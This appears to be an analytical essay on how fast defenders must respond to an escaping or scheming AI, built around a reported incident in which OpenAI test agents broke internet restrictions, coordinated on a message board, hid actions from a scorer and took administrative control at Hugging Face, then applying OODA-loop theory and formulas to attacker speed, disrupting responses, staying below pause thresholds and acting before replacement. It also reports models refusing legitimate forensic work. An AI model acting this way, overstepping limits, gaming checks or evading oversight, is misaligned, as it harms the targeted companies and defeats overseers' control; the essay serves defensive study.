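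The agents were busiest on Saturday, when they carried out 44 per cent of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered. After the intrusion, the company changed its alerts so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes, "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend was part of the problem. If an alert raised at 16:07 on Saturday went unanswered until 09:00 on Monday, the delay would be about 41 hours, roughly three times as long as the agents needed.

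An ordinary weeknight might have given the agents enough time, though. If the same alert had come on a Tuesday afternoon, someone who starts work at nine would have seen it almost 17 hours later, which is still longer than 13 hours. The agents probably didn't choose the weekend. They attacked when they did because OpenAI had restarted its tests that Tuesday. An AI planning a takeover could choose when to act, and might prefer a long public holiday.

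Thirteen hours is a long time for someone on duty with a clear alert. A WeLiveSecurity (2026) commentary on OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat security conference denies that the attack was too fast to stop and blames humans for failing to control the agents. That is a fair description of these hours, because even a response that took all night could have interrupted the agents if somebody had recognised the first command as part of an attack.

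### Which step counts as the first

Hugging Face could not see the agents' progress inside OpenAI. OpenAI had signs much earlier, and its result depends on which of them counts as the first visible step. In the table, the agents again succeed when they gain administrative access at Hugging Face, early on 12 July, and the response ends with OpenAI's containment on 20 July.

| First visible step | $V$ | $D + R$ |
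|---|---|---|
| 12 May: first message | 61 days | 69 days |
| 26 May: first observation by an internal team | 47 days | 55 days |
| 27 June: alert | 15 days | 23 days |
| 5 July: discovery that agents had controlled the server | 7 days | 15 days |
| 8 July: renewed internet access | 4 days | 12 days |
| 11 July: first command at Hugging Face | under 13 hours | about 8½ days |

OpenAI is about eight days late in every row, because moving the start of the visible stage changes $V$ and $D + R$ by the same amount. The choice of start affects only how quickly OpenAI needed to act. It had almost seven weeks to stop the agents if the stage starts on 26 May, but half a day if it starts with the first command at Hugging Face, and few institutions could have stopped them that quickly. People can therefore cite correct intervals from this incident to argue either that AI is too fast for humans or that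 OpenAI was careless.

In the earlier rows, $V$ measures how much warning OpenAI had that something like this might happen, rather than the time left in an existing plan. In May no agent was planning to break into Hugging Face's systems, and most of the agents that did so in July started running after the restart. Even in the last row, the elapsed time is only an upper limit on $V$, because these agents were exploring systems they had never seen and could have been faster with a tested plan.

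Judged by what somebody could have recognised at the time, the warning signs became clearer between 12 May and 5 July. The message of 12 May, which asked whether another agent could upload a file, was odd but hardly a sign of attack. The observation around 26 May was more serious because agents were breaking an explicit restriction on internet access. On 27 June, responders traced unusual scanning of the internal network to ExploitGym agents that were using the package server as a message board. By then they had enough evidence to conclude that the agents were deliberately crossing the limits OpenAI had set. On 5 July they found that agents had gained an administrator's control of the server, which made an innocent explanation unlikely.

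The fairest starting date is therefore probably 27 June, and the latest defensible one is 5 July. If the count starts between those dates, OpenAI had one to two weeks to notice and respond.

The end date of the response is also debatable. If the response ended only when OpenAI fully stopped the model on 25 July, it took 28 days from the June alert and 60 days from the first internal observation. But OpenAI had missed one little-used version from the same family of models, which it found and shut down on 29 July.

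### Why the early signals did not lead to a stop

Sabin (2026) reported for Axios, in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI lost more time by failing to act on warnings than by missing them. In late June and early July, its tools raised alerts and people investigated them, but the tests still went ahead.

OpenAI does not explain the advice of 27 June in its report. One likely reason is that agents taking a hacking test are supposed to attack things. An alert about network scanning would be alarming if it came from an accounting program, but responders who trace it to a hacking test may think they have explained it. Cheating was also familiar, since OpenAI describes *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended, as a common problem in training. Staff who see it every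 week have less reason to treat a new case as an emergency.

Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. An internal team had seen agents exchanging messages in May, and responders saw them doing so again on 27 June. But on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't understand that the message board existed or why it mattered. Wohlstetter found that the same thing had happened before Pearl Harbor. OpenAI also apparently didn't yet know that one of its agents had broken into the Medicare portal eight days before the June alert.

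The third reason is that OpenAI fixed the weakness the agents had used but did not remove their reason for looking for another one. In response to the outage, OpenAI took the compromised server offline on the day it discovered the problem, had a new one running early the next morning, closed the weakness, and reported it to the software's developer. This would have been a good response to a human intruder who had come in through that weakness. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and within about a day agents were back on the internet.

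OpenAI had trained the main model during the weeks when the message board and the internet access existed. Rebuilding the server before the tests restarted deleted the old messages, but the model kept what it had learned. OpenAI thinks this experience probably made the idea of using the server for messages more obvious to the agents.

Stopping the tests would have been less disruptive than most emergency measures. When the server failed, cybersecurity tests were suspended for about two days, which delayed research somewhat. If staff had imposed the same pause on 27 June and kept it until they understood the message board, the July intrusion would probably not have happened. OpenAI concedes that, with the benefit of hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have ...".

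### From the second alert to the stop

Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July without knowing who was behind the attack. When it disclosed the intrusion three days later, it still didn't know which model they were using. But the agents were running on OpenAI's computers, so they could continue elsewhere, and they turned more of their effort to OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its data. It learned that its own agents were the attacker on 20 July, after investigating what it thought was a separate incident. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its agents had collected. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because an attacker had used them. Attribution took four days from the public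 disclosure, even though OpenAI had read it and was in touch with Hugging Face.

The separate incident began with the alert at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July. Responders started stopping the ExploitGym runs 5 hours 34 minutes later, at 17:37. This response was fast by OpenAI's standards over the previous two months, but slower than the agents.

| Event on 19 July | Time since alert |
|---|---|
| Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool | 2 h 40 min |
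| Agents gain full control of one of OpenAI's machines | 3 h 56 min |
| Agents create an administrator account | 4 h 45 min |
| An agent solves its assigned test problem | 5 h 31 min |
| Responders begin stopping the runs | 5 h 34 min |

OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects the people paged to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If staff had followed this rule on 19 July, they would have paused the runs by about 13:00, well before the first event in the table.

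The rule also requires staff to stop a run when they are unsure, instead of letting it continue as they did on 27 June. This will cause more needless pauses.

OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, $D + R$ could have been short enough to prevent the intrusion. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident and knew what to look for, so the result is weaker evidence of how quickly the system would recognise something new.

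### Days of forensic work in hours

AI also helped the defenders. Hugging Face used language models to sort through its security alerts, and it credits this system with connecting the signals that exposed the attack. The detection came too late to prevent administrative access.

Investigators then had to work out what the attacking agents had done. A single analyst spending one minute on each of the 17,600 actions would need about 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks. Most of the actions had failed, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, so the analyst would spend most of that time on dead ends. Hugging Face instead used AI agents to analyze the log. These agents reconstructed the sequence of events, listed the credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this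 took hours instead of the usual days, but nobody did the same work by hand for comparison.

Besides saving time, AI-assisted decoding found four times as many of the stolen secrets as a simple search of the logs, according to noze. If Hugging Face had replaced only the credentials found by the simple search, the attackers could have used the others to return. Hugging Face also began replacing credentials more widely as a precaution, which is the safe choice when a company can't be sure its list of stolen credentials is complete.

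The forensic work was delayed at the start because Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which Hugging Face tried first, refused much of it. Their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face now advises other companies to choose and check such a model before an incident.

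The faster analysis probably did not shorten the 46 hours much. Hugging Face did not recover some of the logs it analysed until it was already pushing the agents out, so much of the reconstruction must have come later. The analysis probably saved time mainly in the clean-up. In an attack where defenders had to understand what was happening before they could act, the same saving would reduce $R$ by the same amount.

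Attackers that try thousands of things also create more work for defenders. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison 2026) quotes Hugging Face's observation that AI agents bring a step increase in "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". Attackers' use of AI can therefore lengthen $D$ and $R$ as well as shorten $V$, and some of what defenders gain from AI analysis only offsets the extra work.

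### How many agents took part

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now publicly available.

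Agents spread discoveries quickly through the board. Within three hours of its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After one agent obtained internal data from Hugging Face early on 11 July, others stopped what they were doing and used the same method. Over 90 per cent of the agents active on the board in that period took part.

The agents still took about eleven and a half hours to get from the first internal data to the first command, even though hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face by the end of that time. Many copies can try different approaches at once, but one of them has to find an approach that works before the next step can begin.

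The defenders seem to have been lucky. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped simultaneously. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them, but do not know which. Activity had therefore dropped considerably by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents about 37 hours later, and nobody knows what the full group would have done in that time.

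The review is not enough to judge how well OpenAI responded. The reviewers spent six days at the company and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were outside the agreed scope, and the reviewers did not see the company's technical report before publication. So no outsider has checked OpenAI's account of the June alert or of the hours after the 19 July alert. OpenAI is the only source for its response times, although it had little reason to invent dates that make it look slow.

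The reviewers' evidence about the agents was also limited. They had some 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, covering a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board, and had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. The records were so long that the reviewers left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It made mistakes, some of which they caught late, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The broad figures are probably sound because they come from counting messages and agents, but descriptions of why agents acted as they did are less certain.

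### Agents that wanted to pass a test

The agents at Hugging Face had no plan to take power. In both accounts of their motives, control of Hugging Face was a means to a good score on ExploitGym. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to know how the automated scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check for and reject answers obtained by cheating.

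The agents tried to hide some of what they had done from the scorer, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. They discussed their plans in thousands of messages on an OpenAI server, and were often explicit in their written reasoning. This affects each of the measured times, because a misaligned AI that was trying to avoid human attention would leave fewer such signs. Its visible stage would begin later, and recognising it would probably take longer.

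The agents also gave up easily. When Hugging Face cancelled their credentials on 13 July, one agent supposed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. An AI that needed to keep its access would have prepared other ways back in, and the lockout might then have been only the start of the response. The agents also weren't trying to do damage. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, whom Forlini quotes, noticed that every potentially destructive command they sent to the company's cloud services was marked as a trial run, which simulates the command without carrying it out. An attacker without such restraint might have done serious harm within the 13 hours.

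In another respect, the case makes AI agents look more dangerous than they usually are. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and had left out the instructions that tell its public products to stay within bounds. In experiments after the incident, adding the instructions and software of a public product made the models over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results suggest that agents in ordinary use would be less likely to start such an attack, and that somebody would stop them sooner. They don't show what would happen if a model tried to get past the reviewer.

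The greatest difference from a takeover is that Hugging Face responded 33 hours late and still recovered, whereas defenders who responded that late to a successful takeover would have no way to regain control. The agents had administrative access for more than a day, but the only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to relate to the test. The company rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, which took a great deal of work.

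## OODA loops and the advantage of deciding faster

The agents that broke into Hugging Face won by finishing early, and they barely reacted when the company locked them out. A more determined attacker could also change course whenever the defenders acted, leaving them to keep responding to a situation that no longer existed. Military writers usually discuss this use of speed using the *OODA loop* (observe, orient, decide, act), a theory of conflict by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd (1927–1997).

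### Boyd's loop

Boyd flew fighters briefly in the Korean War and later taught air combat. He published almost nothing and presented his ideas in briefings that eventually ran to 14 hours. The slides appear in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), and the first set, "Patterns of Conflict", starts with dogfights. Boyd wanted a fighter capable of *fast transients*, abrupt switches from one manoeuvre to another. A pilot with an enemy close behind might slow down so suddenly that the pursuer, still reacting to the previous manoeuvre, flies past and becomes the target.

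Boyd extended this idea to conflict in general. Each side observes what is happening, orients by working out what it means, decides what to do and acts, and the results give it something new to observe. For example, an on-call engineer at an AI company reads an alert, works out whether it comes from a permitted test or an escape, decides whether to pause the system and, if so, pauses it. The detection time $D$ covers observing and enough orienting to recognise the attack. The response time $R$ covers the rest, often over several loops.

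Boyd called orientation "the most important part of the OODA loop" because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. It is the picture of the world that they bring to an event, formed by heritage, culture, past experience and new information. Phone calls changed this picture for the passengers on United 93 and led them to attack their hijackers.

Most diagrams show the loop as a circle of four arrows, but Boyd never drew that circle, according to Grant Hammond, who edited his briefings. Boyd's final sketch, from 1995, has feedback running between the stages and lets orientation guide action directly, so that a practised person can act without stopping to decide. Boyd is partly responsible for the simple version, though, because, as *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* points out, he was still describing a plain sequence of four steps in 1989.

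### Getting inside an opponent's loop

In his briefings, Boyd advised keeping up a quicker pace than the enemy or, preferably, getting inside the enemy's loop. Richards (2018) quotes a summary that defines getting inside the loop as changing the situation faster than the opponent can comprehend it. Opponents then respond to a situation that has already passed, are surprised by the results, and begin to distrust their own information. Boyd listed the effects, from uncertainty and doubt through confusion to panic and chaos, which Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, treats as degrees of collapse.

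Many readers remember only the first half of this advice. The operations research society INFORMS (2010) describes the usual over-simplification as "the shorter OODA loop always wins". Hankins (2018), a historian critical of Boyd, attributes much the same claim to Boyd himself. Hammond calls this claim a widespread misrepresentation in the foreword to *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025), a collection of Boyd's lectures.

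Boyd praises speed in the slides, but he also warns that variety and rapidity without harmony and initiative lead to confusion and eventually chaos on one's own side. His favourite example of fast tempo was the *blitzkrieg*, the German method of breaking through with tanks and aircraft, yet his list of blitzkrieg campaigns includes failures, such as Russia in the winter of 1941–42 and the Ardennes in 1944–45.

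In *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, Daniels (2021) argues that an army can run through its own loop so quickly that it loses touch with what the enemy is doing. It might do better to wait until acting would give it the greatest advantage.

### Outrunning a response and disrupting it

In one slide, Boyd recommends that commanders "compress own time and stretch-out adversary time". These are separate advantages. For someone planning a takeover, the first shortens the time the plan takes, and the second lengthens the time defenders take to notice and respond.

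An attacker *outruns* a response by finishing before it arrives. The defenders take as long as they normally would, but the visible path $V$ is shorter than $D + R$. An attacker *disrupts* a response by slowing it down, which increases $D$, $R$, or both. A plan too slow to outrun its defenders could still succeed this way.

An attacker can disrupt defenders without being very fast. When users reported errors caused by the XZ backdoor, Jia Tan took five days to respond with a new release that removed the errors. People then had no reason to keep looking, so the backdoor went unrecognised for another 19 days. Five days was fast enough because the errors looked like an ordinary bug.

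An attacker can also disrupt a response by doing many things at once. In Boyd's account, the blitzkrieg used multiple thrusts partly because simultaneous attacks lengthen the time the enemy needs to mount a directed response. An AI running as many copies could attack on several fronts at once even if no copy thought faster than a person.

The remedies differ as well. Against an attacker who outruns them, defenders have to detect the plan earlier, respond faster or slow down the rest of it. Against an attacker who disrupts them, they can also choose a measure that still works however the attacker moves. If an AI keeps switching between rented computers, a list of its current machines soon goes out of date, but defenders don't need the list to freeze the account that pays for all of them. They can also hide their response, because an AI that can't read their messages has to guess when to change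 course.

### Counting decision cycles

A simple measure of the opportunity for disruption is the number of attacker cycles that fit into one defender cycle:

$$\rho = \frac{T_{\text{def}}}{T_{\text{think}} + T_{\text{wait}}}$$

$T_{\text{def}}$ is the time the defenders take to complete one loop. $T_{\text{think}}$ is the time the attacker takes to observe, orient and decide, and $T_{\text{wait}}$ is the time before the attacker's action takes effect or returns information. Suppose the defenders meet once a day and the attacker thinks for one minute.

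| Wait after each attacker action | Attacker cycles per defender cycle |
|---|---|
| None | 1,440 |
| 10 minutes | 131 |
| 1 hour | 24 |
| 6 hours | 4 |
| 24 hours | 1 |

If every action needs six hours, perhaps because a person has to answer an email or a supplier has to deliver something, the ratio falls from 1,440 to 4. It would still be 4 if the AI thought instantly. A human gang that needed two hours to think would have a ratio of 3, so the AI's 120-fold advantage in thinking speed gives it one extra cycle a day.

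The ratio counts successive cycles, each using the result of the last. The Hugging Face attackers carried out about 7,700 recorded actions on their busiest day, but they had fewer successive chances than that to adjust their approach, because hundreds of agents were working in parallel and most actions failed.

A high ratio of attacker to defender decision cycles may also confuse defenders less than expected. If they look only once a day, they see the latest state of affairs, and 1,440 changes since yesterday need not confuse them more than one would. The attacker can still use the extra cycles to try things out.

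Even a ratio of 4 can be enough to disrupt a response if each cycle spoils the defenders' work. Suppose they need $r$ undisturbed days to prepare a measure and carry it out, and have to start again whenever the attacker makes a change that invalidates it. If such changes come at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ a day, the average time to complete the response is

$$\frac{e^{\lambda r} - 1}{\lambda}$$

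For a response that needs one undisturbed day, this gives a completion time of 1.7 days at one change a day, 3.2 days at two and 13.4 days at four. The time grows steeply because undisturbed days become rare. At four changes a day, only about 2 per cent of 24-hour periods contain no changes. If the changes came exactly every six hours, the defenders would never finish.

Suppose an AI's plan has five days left to run, and the defenders need one day to recognise it and one undisturbed day to stop it. They have three days to spare. If the AI spends a quarter of its time making changes that interrupt their response, at an average of four a day, its plan takes 6.7 days instead of five. But the average time the defenders need, $D + R$, rises from two days to 14.4. They would still stop the plan in time in about one case in three.

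Faster defenders gain more than proportionally in this model. If they needed six undisturbed hours instead of 24, the average response time would fall from 13.4 days to about ten hours. A countermeasure that is harder to invalidate would also help. If only one change in four forced defenders to start again, a response that needs a full day would take 1.7 days on average. The model assumes that defenders who start again lose all their work, but real defenders can usually keep some of it. It also ignores the risk to the attacker that each change may leave a new trace.

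### Objections to the loop

*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) collects scholars' criticisms of Boyd. Some find the loop too simple and abstract, and of little use outside air combat, for example in a nuclear crisis or an insurgency. Others say that it fails the usual tests of social science, including whether any evidence could show it to be wrong. Unless somebody measures speed and orientation before the outcome is known, the theory fits either result, because a faster winner can be said to have got inside its opponent's loop and a slower winner to have had the better orientation.

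The main reply comes from Frans Osinga, a retired Dutch air commodore who wrote a doctoral dissertation on Boyd. In Johnson's account, Osinga argues that Boyd intended the loop as an analogy for how commanders and organisations cope with the unexpected, and that critics have misread it as a tested model. The loop is much like the "escalation ladder" that the strategist Herman Kahn used to describe how conflicts intensify. This is a fair defence of the loop as a way of thinking, but it implies that the loop cannot predict who will win. Judging whether defenders would be in time still requires estimates of $V$, $D$ and $R$.

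The air-combat evidence is weaker than its reputation. Boyd thought American F-86 pilots beat MiG-15s in Korea because they could see out better and switch manoeuvres faster. Hammond gives the American kill ratio against MiGs as ten to one, though later estimates are much lower. Many American pilots were also veterans of the Second World War, while many Chinese and North Korean pilots had little training, so we can't tell from the ratio how much the faster switching helped. Hankins adds that Boyd's historical examples in an early briefing were "carefully picked". They prove little without a count of the times the faster side lost.

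Evidence from pilot training may support Boyd's emphasis on orientation better than the Korean score supports the advantage of speed. According to *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025), the realistic exercises of the US Navy's Top Gun programme, which began in 1969, dramatically improved pilots' performance. The exercises taught pilots to recognise situations they would otherwise have met for the first time in combat.

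Another objection is that large organisations don't have a single loop. If an army division needs 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 to carry it out, a strict loop would take 36 hours. Critics point out that divisions in the 1991 Gulf War reacted much faster, because they kept observing and planning while they acted. Daniels doubts that the idea works at all once many people are running interdependent loops at different speeds.

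Boyd had partly anticipated this. In his slides, each level, from platoon to theatre of war, has its own cycle, and the cycles are slower at higher levels. He proposed letting junior commanders act at their own pace within an aim that everyone understood.

The ratio depends heavily on which level of the defending organization is measured. The AI attacker whose actions each take six hours completes 28 cycles in the week a committee needs to make one decision. But an engineer who can pause a system within 30 minutes can complete 12 cycles while the attacker waits for one result. The outcome may therefore depend on whether the committee or the engineer has the authority to act.

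Haste can also make a wrong orientation worse. Daniels warns that emphasizing rapid action magnifies the effects of faulty observation, and this applies to attackers as well as defenders. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly because they held a mistaken belief about their test's automated scorer. Faster cycles would have let them break in sooner without correcting that belief.

### Automating the loop

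Much recent military writing is about what happens when AI takes over parts of the loop. Raska (2025) makes the case for speed in *Will AI-Driven "Super-OODA Loops" Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* In Ukraine, AI can scan drone footage in seconds, where people might need hours. Raska expects that within two decades highly autonomous systems will run the whole loop faster than humans can respond, for instance to intercept hypersonic missiles.

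Three months later, in the policy note that discusses Top Gun, Raska put more weight on the dangers. Automation might displace the judgement, adaptability and empathy that matter most when a situation is ambiguous or escalating. It might also create a "digital fog of war", in which several AI systems of uneven reliability each reinterpret the same events until nobody is sure what is happening.

Johnson went further in 2022, arguing that AI cannot reliably take over the human role in understanding a strategic situation. As a general claim about machines, that now looks too strong, since the agents at Hugging Face found their way through systems they had never seen. Johnson's narrower claim is more plausible. It holds that automation is an asset when information is good and the judgement required is fairly predictable. In the early stage of a takeover plan, defenders would have poor information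 and would face judgements that are hard to predict.

White (2026), of the US Army War College, argued that the OODA loop is turning into a straight line, "predict-act", in which a system forecasts what an enemy will do and acts automatically if its confidence passes a preset threshold. Some air-defence systems already work this way. People still decide, but beforehand, when they set the threshold. White objects that such a system can predict an event without understanding why it would happen, which removes the reflection that let the loop correct itself. An enemy could feed the system false data to provoke a predictable reaction.

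Two such systems could also trigger each other. White compares this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing trading algorithms wiped roughly a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. Daniels cites a 2020 RAND wargame in which machine-speed decisions led to quicker escalation, and machines responded less well than people might to signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate.

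Bill Ault, commenting on White's article, thinks the damage starts earlier. White describes systems that merge observing and orienting by combining data from many sensors into one picture for the commander. In Ault's view, this picture only improves observation. The people who receive it still have to ask what is missing and what would show the picture to be wrong, and a system built for speed may leave them no time.

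White would keep automation but make restraint the default response to uncertainty. Commanders would demand near-certainty before automatic action in an unclear crisis and accept less when survival depends on speed. Defenders against a misaligned AI could apply the same default by automatically pausing a model's outside access. The pause takes seconds, staff can reverse it, and it gives them time to orient before anyone orders something more drastic. But an AI that had learned the threshold for triggering the pause could keep every step just below it, so people would still need to examine activity that had never triggered it.

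## What faster thinking is worth

In the visible stage, faster thinking helps an attacker only by disrupting the defenders or shortening the visible path $V$, and it can't shorten all of $V$. An AI might design a machine part in a minute, but the factory still needs a week to make it.

### The speed an attacker needs

Suppose a share $c$ of the visible path consists of thinking, and the attacker now thinks $s$ times as fast. The thinking takes $cV/s$ instead of $cV$. Everything else still takes $(1-c)V$, so the path becomes

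$$V_s = V\left[(1-c) + \frac{c}{s}\right]$$

Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a program never saves more time than that part took.

The attacker outruns the defenders if $V_s < D + R$. Solving for $s$ gives the speed that the attacker has to exceed:

$$s^* = \frac{cV}{D + R - (1-c)V}$$

The denominator is the time the attacker has left for thinking before the defenders respond, after subtracting the time its other tasks take. If it is zero or negative, no thinking speed is high enough.

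Take a plan with a visible path of 60 days, half of it thinking.

| $D + R$ | Speed the attacker must exceed |
|---|---|
| 70 days | none needed, since 60 days is already short enough |
| 50 days | 1.5 times |
| 40 days | 3 times |
| 35 days | 6 times |
| 31 days | 30 times |
| 30 days or less | no speed is enough |

If the defenders need 40 days to respond, the plan finishes first if thinking is more than three times its original speed. Thinking even faster doesn't change the outcome, because the plan takes 33 days at ten times the original speed and just over 30 at a million times.

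Faster thinking therefore changes the winner only when $D + R$ is between 30 and 60 days. Thinking ten times faster is enough to change the winner across most of that range, from 33 to 60 days. Thinking a thousand times faster lowers the 33-day threshold by less than three days.

The share $c$ may be small in a well-prepared plan. An AI can do most of its thinking in the hidden stage, before anyone is trying to stop it, and leave the visible stage for execution and any thinking it can't do in advance, such as reacting to surprises. The Hugging Face agents probably spent a larger share of their time thinking than an attacker with a rehearsed plan would.

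The formula also assumes that the same chain of steps stays critical, which may not hold once part of it speeds up. In the five-step plan, $V$ was 62 days, because 50 days of building equipment ran alongside 20 days of renting computers, and 12 days of work followed. Suppose 40 of the building days are design work. If thinking becomes ten times faster, the building takes 14 days, and the formula gives a path of 26 days. But renting the computers still takes 20 days, which is now longer than the building, so the plan takes 32 days.

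A more serious objection is that an AI can use its speed to find a better plan. If it compares a thousand plans before starting, it may find one that needs ten days of waiting instead of 30. Defenders who respond in 25 days would beat the original plan however fast the AI thinks, but they would lose to a plan that takes ten days of waiting and, at the original thinking speed, ten days of thinking. The formula gives the value of carrying out a particular plan faster, but finding a plan with fewer slow steps can be worth much more.

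### Several chances to recognise the plan

If defenders have several chances to recognise a plan, each has its own threshold. In the earlier three-step example, where the response takes ten days, shortening the time that remains after each step has these effects:

| Remaining time cut by | Days left at the three steps | Chance of interruption |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 30, 12, 3 | 0.6 |
| a quarter | 22.5, 9, 2.25 | 0.2 |
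| a half | 15, 6, 1.5 | 0.2 |
| three quarters | 7.5, 3, 0.75 | 0 |

Cutting the times by a quarter means recognition at the second step comes a day too late, so only the poor detector at the first step still helps. Cutting them by half changes nothing further, because 15 days is still enough for the defenders to respond.

If half of the remaining time at each step is spent thinking, the attacker needs to think only slightly more than 1.5 times as fast to bring the chance down to 0.2. No speed can reduce it further, because that would require cutting the remaining time by more than two thirds, and faster thinking can cut it by at most half.

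### When the times are uncertain

These thresholds are sharp only if we know exactly how long the defenders take. If $D + R$ varies, each extra bit of speed makes the attacker slightly more likely to finish first. The table shows that chance, assuming $D + R$ is normally distributed with a mean of 40 days.

| Thinking speed | $V_s$ | $D + R$ always 40 days | Standard deviation 3 days | Standard deviation 10 days |
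|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 days | 0% | about 0% | 2% |
| 2 | 45 days | 0% | 5% | 31% |
| 3 | 40 days | tie | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 33 days | 100% | 99% | 76% |
| 100 | 30.3 days | 100% | over 99% | 83% |

With a standard deviation of ten days, the first doubling of speed adds 29 percentage points to the attacker's chances. Going from a tenfold to a hundredfold speedup adds about seven points.

Uncertainty also gives speed some value in cases where the formula gives it none. If $D + R$ averages 30 days with the same standard deviation, an attacker who thinks instantly wins half the time, compared with about one time in 700 at the original speed. An attacker who doesn't know how quickly the defenders will respond therefore has reason to want more speed than the average case requires.

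The same thing happens with the EASI formula from Bennett and Sasser. Repeating the reactor exercise from Sandia National Laboratories with a faster intruder gives these results:

| Intruder's times | Chance of interruption with fixed times | With variable times |
|---|---|---|
| As in the exercise | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Cut by a quarter | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Cut by half | 0.01 | 0.08 |

With fixed times, cutting the intruder's times by a quarter makes the defence fail, because only 123 seconds remain after the last useful sensor and the guards need 146. With variable times, the guards are sometimes quick enough anyway, and the second cut lowers their chances further.

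### Deadlines on the hidden stage

Thinking faster during the hidden stage changes neither $V$ nor $D + R$, but it reduces the risks of discovery that build up over time. It can also be decisive if the AI has to finish preparing by a certain date.

One possible deadline is the AI's replacement. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical company in March 2028 whose current model has automated software engineering. The company is preparing a more capable successor, and its safety team doesn't know whether the current model is scheming. If the model is scheming and expects its successor to have different goals, it may have to act before the company replaces it.

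A deadline makes the total length of the plan matter again. Suppose the replacement is due in 180 days, and the AI's plan needs 240 days of hidden preparation, including 160 days of thinking, followed by 20 visible days that require no thinking. At the original speed, the plan takes 260 days and fails. If the AI thinks more than twice as fast, the preparation takes less than 160 days and the plan finishes in time.

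An AI facing replacement might attempt a takeover despite poor odds because waiting would be worse, or it might accept a deal instead. Early schemers too weak to take over may have no other good options, so *Making deals with early schemers* suggests paying them to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. Replacement no longer sets a deadline if the AI has hidden a copy of itself where the company can't delete it, or if it expects its successor to share its goals.

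A rival can also set a deadline. If two misaligned AI systems are preparing separate takeovers, the one that moves first may block the other, so each system's speed matters relative to its rival's. If both think ten times as fast, neither necessarily gains an advantage, and the one with fewer slow steps in its plan may move first.

Defences may also improve while the attacker prepares. ITPro's *Researchers create cyber attack strike time formula* describes a University of Michigan model of this problem for cyberattacks. The attacker in the model holds a resource, such as an unpatched weakness. Its *stealth* is the chance that it will still work after the attacker uses it, and its *persistence* is the chance that it will still work later if the attacker waits. The attacker wants to wait until the stakes are high enough, but low persistence favours acting early because somebody may close the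 weakness first.

Improving defences can greatly raise the speed an attacker needs. Return to the plan with a 60-day visible path, half of it thinking, against defenders who need 40 days. Threefold speed was the threshold. Now suppose that the plan also needs 12 months of hidden preparation, half of it thinking, and that the defenders cut a day from $D + R$ every month until the visible stage begins. The attacker then wins only if

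$$30 + \frac{30}{s} < 40 - \left(6 + \frac{6}{s}\right)$$

which requires a speed above nine. If the defenders improved by two days a month instead, no speed would be enough, because the six months of preparation that aren't thinking would give them time to cut $D + R$ to 28 days.

### Computer worms

A computer *worm* is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. It is the limiting case for speed because its spread never has to wait for a person or a factory. If $c$ counts all the work that faster machines can speed up, then $c$ is close to 1 for a worm and $s^*$ becomes $V/(D + R)$, so a fast enough worm can beat any defender who needs time to act.

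The Slammer worm began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, through a weakness in Microsoft database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). It carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic overloaded networks, disabled cash machines and contributed to cancelled flights.

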